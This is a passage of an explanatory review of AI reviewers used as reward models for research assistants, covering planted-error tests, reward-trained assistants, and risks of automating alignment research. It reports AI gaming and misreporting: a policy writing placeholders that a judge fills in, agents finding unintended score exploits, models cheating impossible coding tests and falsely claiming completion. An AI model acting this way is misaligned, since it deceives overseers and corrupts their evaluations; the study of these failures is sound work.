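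To measure how much wrong work AI judges accept, researchers need work that is already known to be wrong. The judges' tendency to give upper-middling marks doesn't show how much they accept, and neither does the consistency of their scores.

### Planting errors in papers

Most tests of AI reviewers compare their comments or scores with those of human reviewers, so an AI that misses the same errors as people can do very well. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted known errors into 257 papers from AI conferences and counted how many each reviewer caught. They had a language model map how each paper's claims and evidence depended on one another, and rewrote passages to create 1,164 contradictions. Some contradicted a paper's main claim and others only a minor detail.

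Their own reviewing system, built on a 2025 model, caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions of main claims, about four times as many as the next-best existing system. An error counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. Real errors were much harder to find. On papers withdrawn by their authors because of a mistake, the system raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and identified the exact mistake in 16%. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, outside the system's speciality, which may explain part of the difference. Planted errors may also be easier to notice because the altered sentences don't always fit the surrounding text.

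Human reviewers do poorly on planted errors too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers in a test of this kind found one error or none. In a 1998 test described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight errors. These counts may slightly understate how many errors reviewers can detect, since a reviewer who finds one fatal error has little reason to list the rest.

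Two studies from November 2026 tested newer AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors, from small slips to glaring contradictions, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

| | Planted errors | Best AI reviewer caught | Weakest AI reviewer caught |
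|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 | 71% | 30% |
| Astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 1% |
| Machine learning | 180 | 81% | 2% |

The best systems seem to do better than the BMJ reviewers, though nobody tested both groups on the same papers. The weakest results matter more to anyone who wants to build a reward model, because they came from OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews. Another small model specialised for reviewing caught less than 3% of errors. Both were far smaller than the leading systems, so Zubeldia and colleagues can't separate the effect of size from that of training. But OpenReviewer-8B failed even on machine-learning papers, the kind it was trained on, so a model can train on tens of thousands of reviews without learning to find errors.

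Combining reviewers helps. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were all omissions, made by removing something whose absence a careful reader should notice. One paper no longer stated that it reported every measure the researchers had taken, and no AI reviewer asked about it. A policy trained against such reviewers could learn that leaving out an awkward fact is safer than misstating it.

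A research assistant also needs reviewers who can find errors in plans, before there are any results to check. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) rewrote experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers as plans of about a thousand words. They then made a second version of each plan with a serious methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than its rival. The two versions usually differed in only about 2% of the text.

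Leading models saw both versions of each plan and had to choose the sounder one. The best chose correctly in both presentation orders about 78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They did worse when they scored each plan on its own, which is closer to what a reward model does. Claude Opus 5 gave the sound plan the higher score in 69% of pairs, against 50% for chance. These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because the team removed the easiest pairs and estimates that about 14% of the rest don't contain a clear flaw.

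In their explanations, the models sometimes identified the flaw but treated it as acceptable because the plan disclosed it openly, described it in precise detail, or followed common practice. A policy trained for their approval could easily learn to exploit this by adding detail and disclosure to a bad plan. Telling the models that one version contained a flaw made them more accurate, so a developer should ask reviewers to look for the most serious error before they give a score.

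### What reviewers need if their verdicts are to be a reward

Reviewers need enough time to check the work. A passage in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but reviewers had only three minutes. People with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers, so humans could do the task given enough time. The right amount of time depends on the work, and a developer can find it by giving some reviewers twice as long and seeing whether they catch more errors.

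Reviewers also need access to the evidence, which means the data, code and cited works for a paper, and the earlier results it relies on for an experiment plan. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom have the data and code behind an analysis, and realistically wouldn't have time to check them anyway. The reward model needs the same material as the reviewers, or it will learn to predict approval from style.

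Giving a reviewer access to sources doesn't help if the reviewer never opens them. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, an AI agent that could download cited papers never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. A system that had to open the cited papers caught 47%. The requirement made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models already knew the literature better.

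Finally, a developer needs to know how many planted errors the reviewers catch and how often they reject sound work. Let k be the catch rate and a the chance that a reviewer rejects a sound plan. If a reviewer rejects every plan in which they find an error, and false alarms are equally likely in sound and flawed plans, then a sound plan is approved with probability 1 − a and a flawed one with probability (1 − a)(1 − k). The policy's gain from fixing the flaw is

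(1 − a) − (1 − a)(1 − k) = (1 − a)k

With a false-alarm rate (a) of 10%, the policy gains 30 points by fixing an error if the reviewer catches a third of errors, and 64 points if the reviewer catches 71%. If the reviewer objects to everything, they catch every error, but the policy gains nothing by fixing one because a is 100%. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, so the 71% catch rate alone doesn't show how good a reward the best system would provide.

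False alarms can be fairly rare. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 83% of the mistakes that an AI checker reported in published papers, and the checker caught 60% of planted ones. But a correct objection isn't always a reason to reject a paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' main system raised about seven objections per astrophysics paper with no planted errors, and only 2.8% of these were clearly false according to their checks. A developer who rejected every paper with a valid objection would reject nearly everything, so the score has to depend on how serious each error is.

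Developers also have to measure the catch rate again as training goes on. In the programming experiment, reviewers approved 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% after it, so the catch rate fell from 70% to 52%. To track such changes, a developer could plant errors in some of the policy's latest plans at every expert check, without telling the reviewers which plans. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate near 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

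Even a high catch rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

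## Research assistants trained on reviewers' scores

Several teams have trained AI research assistants on records of what other researchers approved, such as conference reviews, citation counts and accepted papers. Each team reports that training improved its assistant, but the teams sometimes measured the improvement with the same model that had supplied the reward, or a very similar one.

### A paper writer and its simulated reviewers

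The most literal approach is to have one model write papers and another review them. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reviewing model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It reads a whole paper and writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most favourable, each with a score out of 10. The average score is the writing model's reward.

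To test CycleReviewer, the team held back one human reviewer's score for each paper and used the average of the other scores as the reference. The held-back scores differed from the reference by an average of 1.16 points, and CycleReviewer's scores by 0.92. CycleReviewer's average error was therefore 21% lower, although the abstract gives 26.89%.

CycleReviewer's mean squared error was 1.43, compared with 2.34 for human reviewers, but this doesn't show that it judges papers better than they do. It outputs an average, which tends to be closer to another average than one person's opinion is. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.33, as at ICLR 2025, a program that gave every paper the same middling score would have an error of about 1.5, which is also lower than the human reviewers'. CycleReviewer's predictions of which papers the conference accepted are better evidence. They were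 right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for an individual reviewer, so CycleReviewer seems to be about as informative as one reviewer.

The writing model, CycleResearcher, first learned to imitate about 12,700 accepted machine-learning papers. The team then gave it the reference lists of recent papers and had it write three new papers from each list. CycleReviewer scored the three, and over several rounds the team trained CycleResearcher to be more likely to write papers like the best one and less likely to write papers like the worst. To save time, they had the model make up its experimental results, so the reward couldn't depend on whether a method worked, only on whether the paper read as if it had.

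The smallest version's papers scored an average of 5.12 without reinforcement learning and 5.36 with it. Human-written preprints averaged 5.24, and accepted papers averaged 5.69. But CycleReviewer gave all of these scores, and the training was meant to raise CycleReviewer's scores, so the results are evidence only that training raised those scores.

The team also had the model write up to 100 papers at a time and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, which raised the average score to 7.02. Three experts rated papers chosen this way at 4.8 on average. They gave 3.6 to papers from the AI Scientist, an earlier system that prompts commercial models to do research. Real submissions to ICLR 2024 had averaged 5.5. The experts therefore rated the selected papers below the average submission, although CycleReviewer had scored them well above accepted human papers. The experts may have been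 unusually strict, but keeping the highest-scoring paper also favours papers that CycleReviewer overrates.

The experts didn't rate any papers from before the reinforcement learning, so their scores can't show whether it helped.

CycleReviewer also seems of little use for judging ideas. *IdeaReward* tested it on short summaries of ideas, and CycleReviewer picked the better-reviewed idea 51.7% of the time and the more cited one 50.1%, where chance is 50%. The test is a little unfair, because CycleReviewer was trained on whole papers.

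### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citations instead of reviews, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. The team made 720,341 pairs of preprints, matched by field and period, and trained a model to predict which preprint in each pair had more citations. The model, Scientific Judge, receives only titles, abstracts and dates. It writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and gets a reward only if the choice is right.

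The table shows the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version before and after this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
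| Citations in biology, a field missing from the training data | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The results for later papers are convincing because those papers appeared after the starting model's release, so it can't have been trained on them. Accuracy on them rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. It also rose on pairs of papers by the same researcher, so Scientific Judge hasn't just learned which groups get cited most. The gains were about half as large in fields it wasn't trained on.

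The 88.5% for review scores is less impressive than it looks because the pairs were easier to judge than most at a conference. The team used only papers in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. On *IdeaReward*'s pairs of accepted and rejected ideas, which have much smaller gaps, Scientific Judge was right only 51.6% of the time. It did better on citations, at 60.6%.

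Scientific Judge also agreed with experts on only 20% of pairs that contained one human idea and one AI idea. Random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so the judge must have been favouring something the experts didn't, perhaps the polish of AI writing.

The team then used a smaller Scientific Judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. It wrote eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compared every idea with the other seven. An idea that beat five of the others earned a reward of 5/7. Because the reward was the share of comparisons an idea won, the best of eight poor ideas still earned a high reward.

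After training, Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons, each decided by a majority vote of three large language models. These judges came from different companies than the reward model but received the same instructions as it did, to predict which idea would get more citations. Their majority vote is right for 84.4% of pairs of published papers, but that accuracy may not carry over to ideas from a model trained to score well with a similar judge.

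One of the team's own comparisons is a reason for doubt. They also trained the generator against the 4-billion-parameter model as it was before its training on citations, and this generator won 73.0% of its comparisons. A general-purpose judge could therefore account for 23 of the 31.5 percentage points by which Scientific Thinker beat an even split. Part of this gain could be real, because general-purpose models have some ability to predict which work gets cited. But the models may also favour similar writing styles. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested language models as judges of research ideas while varying the style of the text. Style substantially changed their scores, including those for feasibility, which shouldn't depend on wording.

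The team acknowledges that it relied mainly on language models to evaluate the ideas and that nobody carried them out.

### Rubrics taken from published papers

Reviewers' approval can also influence the reward indirectly, through the papers they accepted. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. The policy, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model then graded the plan against the rubric.

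A copy of the model can usefully grade the original's plans because the copy has the rubric, and checking a plan against a list is easier than thinking of everything on the list. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general rules, such as being specific and not wasting money or effort. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan is too long.

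Some rubric requirements describe the published solution more than the problem. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. Its rubric required a trial-and-error method, which wasn't in the goal, so a plan that solved the problem another way would lose a point.

The team tested the result with human judges once, at the end. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the model's plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal and 45 minutes allowed per comparison. They rated 84% of the rubric requirements as necessary for a good plan, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements. (The abstract gives this as 70% of goals.) The average score was 7.3 out of 10 for plans from before training and 7.9 for plans from after it.

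| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The experts still preferred them overall, but a laboratory with little money might not.

The experts agreed much more about which model was better overall than about which plan was better for a particular goal. All three preferred the same plan for 33 of the 100 goals, and in 31 of these it was the trained model's. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan for each goal, we would expect all three to agree on about 37 goals. Tied scores may hide some agreement. Still, the 70% preference rate is good evidence that training helped on average, though it is little help in identifying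 which individual plans improved.

Goel and colleagues also found over-optimisation during training. They had Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, grade plans with the same rubrics. Its grades rose along with the frozen copy's until about step 120. After that, the frozen copy's grades kept rising without a matching improvement in Sonnet's. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the team suspects led the weaker grader to score them too highly, so they used the version from step 100.

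The grades for individual criteria revealed a problem that the total score hid. The frozen copy's grades for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while Sonnet's fell. Sonnet's grades were probably right, since the human experts later complained about feasibility. A developer who tracks each criterion separately can see this kind of drift while the overall score is still improving.

In a smaller experiment, a KL penalty limited learning. Sonnet judged that plans met 23.3% of requirements after training with the penalty, compared with 29.7% after training without it. The team read some of the plans from training without the penalty and saw no obvious signs of reward hacking.

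### A panel that rarely approves

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer research questions taken from accepted conference papers. A judge compared each proposed idea with the paper's own abstract. The reward was 1 if the core method matched and 0 if it didn't. The team chose this design because language models are better at recognising similarity than at judging novelty.

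The policy learned ways to cheat. In the strangest one, it wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge could see the question and the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave the policy a reward of 1.

To find a judge that was harder to fool, the team tried more than 50 sets of instructions. They tested them on 177 ideas from earlier training runs, including some that had exploited previous judges. Seven experts had labelled each idea by majority vote. Two measures are useful here:

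- *precision*: the share of approved ideas that deserved approval;
- *recall*: the share of deserving ideas that the judge approved.

A single model that answered yes or no directly had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.49. A judge with one "analyst", which broke the idea and the abstract down into their methods before comparing them, had a precision of 0.906. The final panel, in which two analysts debated the match and an evaluator decided, had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.30.

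### Why false approvals do more harm

A precision of 0.906 means that out of 1,000 approved ideas, 906 deserve approval and 94 don't. How much harm the 94 do depends on whether they have anything in common. If they are unrelated mistakes, the policy can't learn much from them. But suppose they all use one trick, like the placeholder, which the judge approves every time, and that the judge approves 10% of the policy's honest ideas, all of which deserve it. At a precision of 0.906, the trick would then make up only about 1% of what the policy writes.

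The trick earns ten times as much reward as the average honest idea, so training makes it more common. The table shows what happens if each round of training doubles the odds that the policy uses the trick instead of writing an honest idea.

| | At the start | After seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that use the trick | 1% | 57% |
| Outputs the judge approves | 11% | 61% |
| Precision | 91% | 7% |

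The judge hasn't changed, and the reward has risen more than fivefold. In real training the honest ideas would improve too, which this example leaves out.

A false rejection withholds a reward from a good idea without rewarding a bad one. If the judge approves some good ideas and no bad ones, good ideas still earn more on average, so the policy learns in the right direction, only more slowly.

We can estimate how much more slowly the policy would learn from the panel. The panel made no false approvals, so its overall accuracy of 0.78 implies that about 31% of the 177 ideas deserved approval. If the policy's ideas in training were as good as these, the panel would approve about 9% of them. The policy wrote eight ideas per question and learned only from differences in reward among them, so it would learn nothing from the roughly 45% of questions for which the panel rejected all eight. With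 the single yes-or-no judge, the share would be about 20%.

On ordinary ideas, the single judge gives the policy a stronger incentive to produce good work than the panel does. It approves 49% of deserving ideas and about 4% of the others, a difference of 45 percentage points, compared with 30 for the panel. Precision matters more than this difference only because a policy in training keeps finding and repeating whatever the judge wrongly approves.

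False rejections can also do lasting harm if they follow a pattern. A judge that rejects 70% of good ideas at random slows the policy's learning, but if the judge rejects every good idea of an unfamiliar kind, the policy learns not to propose that kind. In this project, a good idea that differs from the published one receives no reward even when the judge makes no mistakes. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known work.

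The perfect precision is also less certain than it sounds. A recall of 0.30 means the panel approved only about 17 of the 177 ideas, and 17 correct approvals are consistent with a true precision as low as about 84%. The team ran the panel five times, but always on the same 177 ideas, which they had also used to choose the panel from many alternatives. They call the panel a "foolproof" gatekeeper, which goes too far, because a policy trained against it may learn tricks that no earlier policy had used.

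Human experts rated the trained model's ideas on 30 open questions contributed by doctoral students. Compared with the starting model, the trained model scored higher for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model had an advantage because it wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it selected as most novel, while the starting model seems to have had only one attempt. A language-model judge also preferred the trained model's ideas without this selection, so training probably helped, but the experts' scores don't show by how much.

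### What happens to the variety of ideas

A research assistant that proposes one excellent idea and 99 useless ones can be more valuable than one that proposes 100 decent ones. Training by reward increases the average score, and a policy can raise it by repeating a few safe ideas.

This happens even when the reward has nothing to do with taste. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code and runs the experiments, then used the results as the reward. In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model. Two common modifications accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 after 68 rounds. The average reward rose, but the best result in each batch showed no clear improvement.

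In a second task, on mathematical reasoning, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, still below the 48% that the original program reached with no new idea. Experiments that failed to run counted as zero, so the policy had probably learned mainly to propose simple ideas that would run. The team also tried an evolutionary search, which builds on the best ideas so far without changing the model's parameters. It found a method that reached 69.4%.

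*REI* (2026) also found this narrowing in a system that proposes improvements to recommendation software. Changes to the training loss can improve the score immediately, so they earn rewards more easily than changes that take several rounds of work to improve it. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes this narrowing as a general effect of training a language model on a single score.

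A small calculation shows why a slight preference can crowd out everything else. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the starting probability of each idea by a factor proportional to

exp(reward / β)

Suppose familiar ideas win 55% of their comparisons and unusual ones 50%. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a familiar idea by e^0.5, or about 1.6. With β = 0.001, the value used for Scientific Thinker, it multiplies them by e^50, which is about 5 followed by 21 zeros. Real training stops long before that, but a KL penalty this weak does almost nothing to preserve variety. The other three assistants were trained without a KL penalty.

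A reward based on present taste also determines which ideas survive. Bao and colleagues found that scientists' ratings favour safe hypotheses. Citation counts favour popular subjects, and a paper whose importance people recognise only after ten years counts as a failure until then. Rubrics and abstracts from accepted papers favour those papers' solutions. A policy trained on any of these signals will tend to abandon good ideas that today's researchers would misjudge.

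The damage could spread if many laboratories used the same assistant. The reviews and citation counts of its papers would help train the next judge, which would then learn to favour a narrower range of research.

Developers can measure the loss of variety by sampling a hundred or more ideas for the same question before and after training, sorting them by method, and reporting the best idea as well as the average. Preventing it is harder. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that were too similar, but saw no clear benefit early in training and stopped the experiment.

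### Who confirmed the gains

Training is expected to raise the reward, so a higher reward is weak evidence that the assistant improved. Stronger evidence would be an improvement measured by a judge or outcome independent of the reward.

| Assistant | Source of the reward | Who compared it with the model before training | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues: paper writer | A model of conference reviewers | The same model | No |
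| *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*: idea generator | A model of citation counts | Three other language models with the same instructions | Weak |
| Salimi and colleagues: idea generator | A panel that looks for a match with an accepted paper | Human experts, but with ten attempts against one | Partial |
| Goel and colleagues: plan writer | A copy of the model, with rubrics from papers | 25 human experts | Yes, by expert judgement |

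Only the rubric-trained plan writer clearly passes. The experts who judged its plans played no part in the reward, and they compared the same model before and after training. 73% of the time, they expected the trained model's plans to lead to better outcomes, but this was a forecast. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study, the AI ideas lost their early lead once researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each one. None of these four projects carried out the trained assistant's proposals, and Ye and Benton did not carry out Haiku 4.5's experiment plans.

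The main reason is probably the amount of work involved. At 103 hours each, carrying out 30 plans from before training and 30 from after would take about 6,200 hours, compared with 225 for the experts' ratings. For some machine-learning ideas, developers could use an automatic system like the one Si and colleagues built, which successfully ran over 90% of the ideas from two Claude models in one of its two tasks. A team could train an assistant on reviewers' scores, run its ideas from before and after training, and see whether the ideas reviewers approve of also work better.

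## Relying on such assistants for AI safety research

When a research assistant proposes a bad change to recommendation software, the company loses some time and money and then tries something else. A mistake in AI safety research could be harder to undo, because companies may use that research to decide whether a powerful AI system is safe to release. Safety researchers have far more ideas than time to test them, so a leading proposal is for AI to do a growing share of the work. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues explained how handing this work to AI could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

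They write about *alignment* research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the plan they examine, people and AI agents work together to align the next, more capable generation of agents, and combine their evidence into an *overall safety assessment*. This assessment estimates the probability that the new agents are *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the company puts the new agents to work, including on the assessment of the generation after them. Over time, people hand over more of the research to the agents.

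Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that a company could fail to align the next generation of AI systems while believing it had succeeded. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation, since the company would then at least know it had failed.

### From a missed error to a wrong assessment

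Bowkis and colleagues start from the claim that alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they measure substitutes, such as the agent's answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to decide how much a good result on the substitute reveals about the real system. Even a task that looks crisp, such as an automatic search for bad behaviour, involves deciding which behaviour to look for and how to interpret the results. There are no known correct answers against which to check these decisions, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make consistent errors in them.

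If developers train AI assistants to produce safety research that reviewers approve of, the assistants learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice, and the errors reviewers miss remain. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in a body of work, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The work now has 30 errors instead of 100, but reviewers catch only 10 of them. Since they used to find 80, they may conclude that the work has almost no errors left.

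In this example, the number of missed errors stays at 20. It would rise if the assistant also learned to replace errors that reviewers catch with errors they miss. The programs that misled reviewers after training are some evidence that this might happen.

The missed errors then feed into the overall safety assessment. An agent might overestimate how much an honesty test reveals about behaviour outside the test, and the assessment would repeat the mistake. The assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is right, if whoever combines the papers treats them as independent evidence when they all depend on the same assumption.

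Finally, researchers may not correct a wrong assessment in time. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and their long belief in it did little harm. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a post on a discussion forum, describes a trade-off between the directness and the safety of feedback. Releasing a system and watching it is the most direct way to learn what it will do, but also the most dangerous.

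Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, explained why in an interview Reed recorded in June 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which at one point seemed superhuman in games against itself but then lost badly to a person. Its developers fixed the problem by adjusting the training. Somebody eventually notices when a mistake of this kind makes a model weak, but a mistake in alignment could produce a model that seems fine until it does something nobody can reverse.

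This last step is most convincing for systems well beyond human ability. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Developers found both problems before anything terrible happened. Irving agrees that companies get some chance to learn from current models, but he expects behaviour to change in ways they can't foresee once AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it.

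### Why AI errors could be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers want approval too, and many of their mistakes get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot.

Training selects for approval much more strongly than a scientific career does. A scientist might receive a few hundred reviews in a lifetime, whereas training Ye and Benton's policy took about 100,000 grades.

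Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming test", which could reveal its purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Agents are also more likely than human researchers to all make the same mistake. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model acquire the same biases.

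Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them carefully, so reviewers will feel pressure to hurry and will probably miss errors they could have found with more time.

Lastly, aligning a system far more capable than people may require arguments that no person can follow. People could not find the errors in such arguments, however long they looked.

The first three reasons apply to how developers train AI now, while the last is a prediction about future systems. The volume of papers may not be entirely a disadvantage, because agents can also check them, and the best AI reviewers caught most planted errors. But if the checkers are copies of the agents that wrote the papers, they will probably miss many of the same errors.

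### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the danger of related errors with ten research papers, each of which provides some evidence that the next generation of agents isn't scheming. The papers all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If people treat the papers as independent evidence, they will be far too confident that the agents aren't scheming.

A made-up example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that before reading any papers, we think the new agents are equally likely to be dangerous or safe, so the odds of danger are 1 to 1. If each paper halves the odds, then after ten papers they are 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, and the probability of danger is about 0.1%.

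Now suppose there is a fixed 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers tell us nothing and the probability of danger is still 50%. Averaging over the two cases gives

probability of danger = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times the first estimate, even though nobody misread any of the papers. The table shows the effect of adding more papers.

| Papers | Assumption certainly true | 10% chance that it is false |
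|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

If an assumption has a 10% chance of being false, papers that rely on it can never reduce the probability of danger below 5%, however many the agents write. If the probability is already down to 5.1%, ten more such papers would barely reduce it, but a single paper that halves the odds without relying on the assumption would reduce it to 2.6%.

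The true figure could be higher than 5%, because reassuring results can be a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose that if the assumption is true, a paper always gives a reassuring result when the agents are safe, and does so half the time when they are dangerous. If the assumption is false, the result is always reassuring. Ten reassuring papers then raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%, and the probability that the agents are dangerous is about 9%.

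People will notice some of these connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but they may miss an assumption that everyone in the field makes. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new generation of agents gains an ability that many earlier papers had ruled out, all of those papers fail at once.

A company could try to simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the company would then have to trust the agent's choice. They suggest borrowing methods from engineers who write safety cases. These engineers sometimes map how the pieces of evidence depend on each other and use the map to calculate the overall probability. Such a map can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

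### Treating safety research as ordinary science

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about a large part of this work. The essay sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Research that aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, is the easiest to evaluate. Normal science comes next, where people run experiments and argue about what the results mean. Conceptual research is the hardest, because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Relativity, though a great conceptual achievement, wouldn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because people could test its predictions.

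Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science. People have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, so they should be able to evaluate this research too, even when an AI has done it. AI companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem of evaluating AI research, since failing to do so would hold back AI in every other science. Carlsmith grants that their solutions might come too late for alignment, and that mistakes in other fields might matter less.

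Carlsmith hopes that empirical research can help with conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments to find which training methods make an AI's arguments more reliable, and people could then use the best methods to train AIs that help with the conceptual questions.

Carlsmith's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is partly about why science has a good record. His optimism applies directly to safety assessments if reviewers can usually tell good work from bad on first reading, but the NeurIPS experiments showed that their first verdicts are fairly unreliable. Science seems to owe more of its success to the years after publication, when other people try to use a result and find out whether it holds up. An assessment that a company needs before releasing a system can't benefit from this later testing.

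The empirical part can also help less than it first appears to. If an AI points out a flaw in a safety argument, a person can check whether the flaw is real, but a report that the argument has no flaws gives them nothing in particular to check. In Litvak's test, the errors that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions.

### Nine agents and $18,000

Anthropic has tested how well agents do on alignment problems with a measurable answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents a problem meant to resemble people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, many of them incorrectly. The task is to train a stronger model using only those labels, so that it outperforms the weak one.

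The score was again the performance gap recovered, where 0% means no improvement over the weak model and 100% means matching a strong model trained on the correct labels. In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, as a reward model does.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have spent about 110 hours, so the agents had far more time. But hiring researchers for 800 hours would have cost much more than $18,000.

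The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The result therefore doesn't mean that they had solved 97% of the general problem. They also found several ways to raise the score without doing the intended task, none of which the researchers had predicted. When the researchers blocked some of these, the agents found others.

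Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, which the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they didn't adapt the method well enough. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

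Wen and colleagues could understand all of the agents' methods, and checking them took much less time than they would have needed to invent them. This suggests that people can follow AI research, at least for now.

### Training away ten measured failings

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train failings out of a small open model. They chose ten failings that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion), and helping with harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failing for up to 48 hours.

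The design makes it hard to succeed by fitting one test:

- Each failing had three to five benchmarks, and the score was a geometric mean. A method that failed to improve on any one of them scored zero overall.
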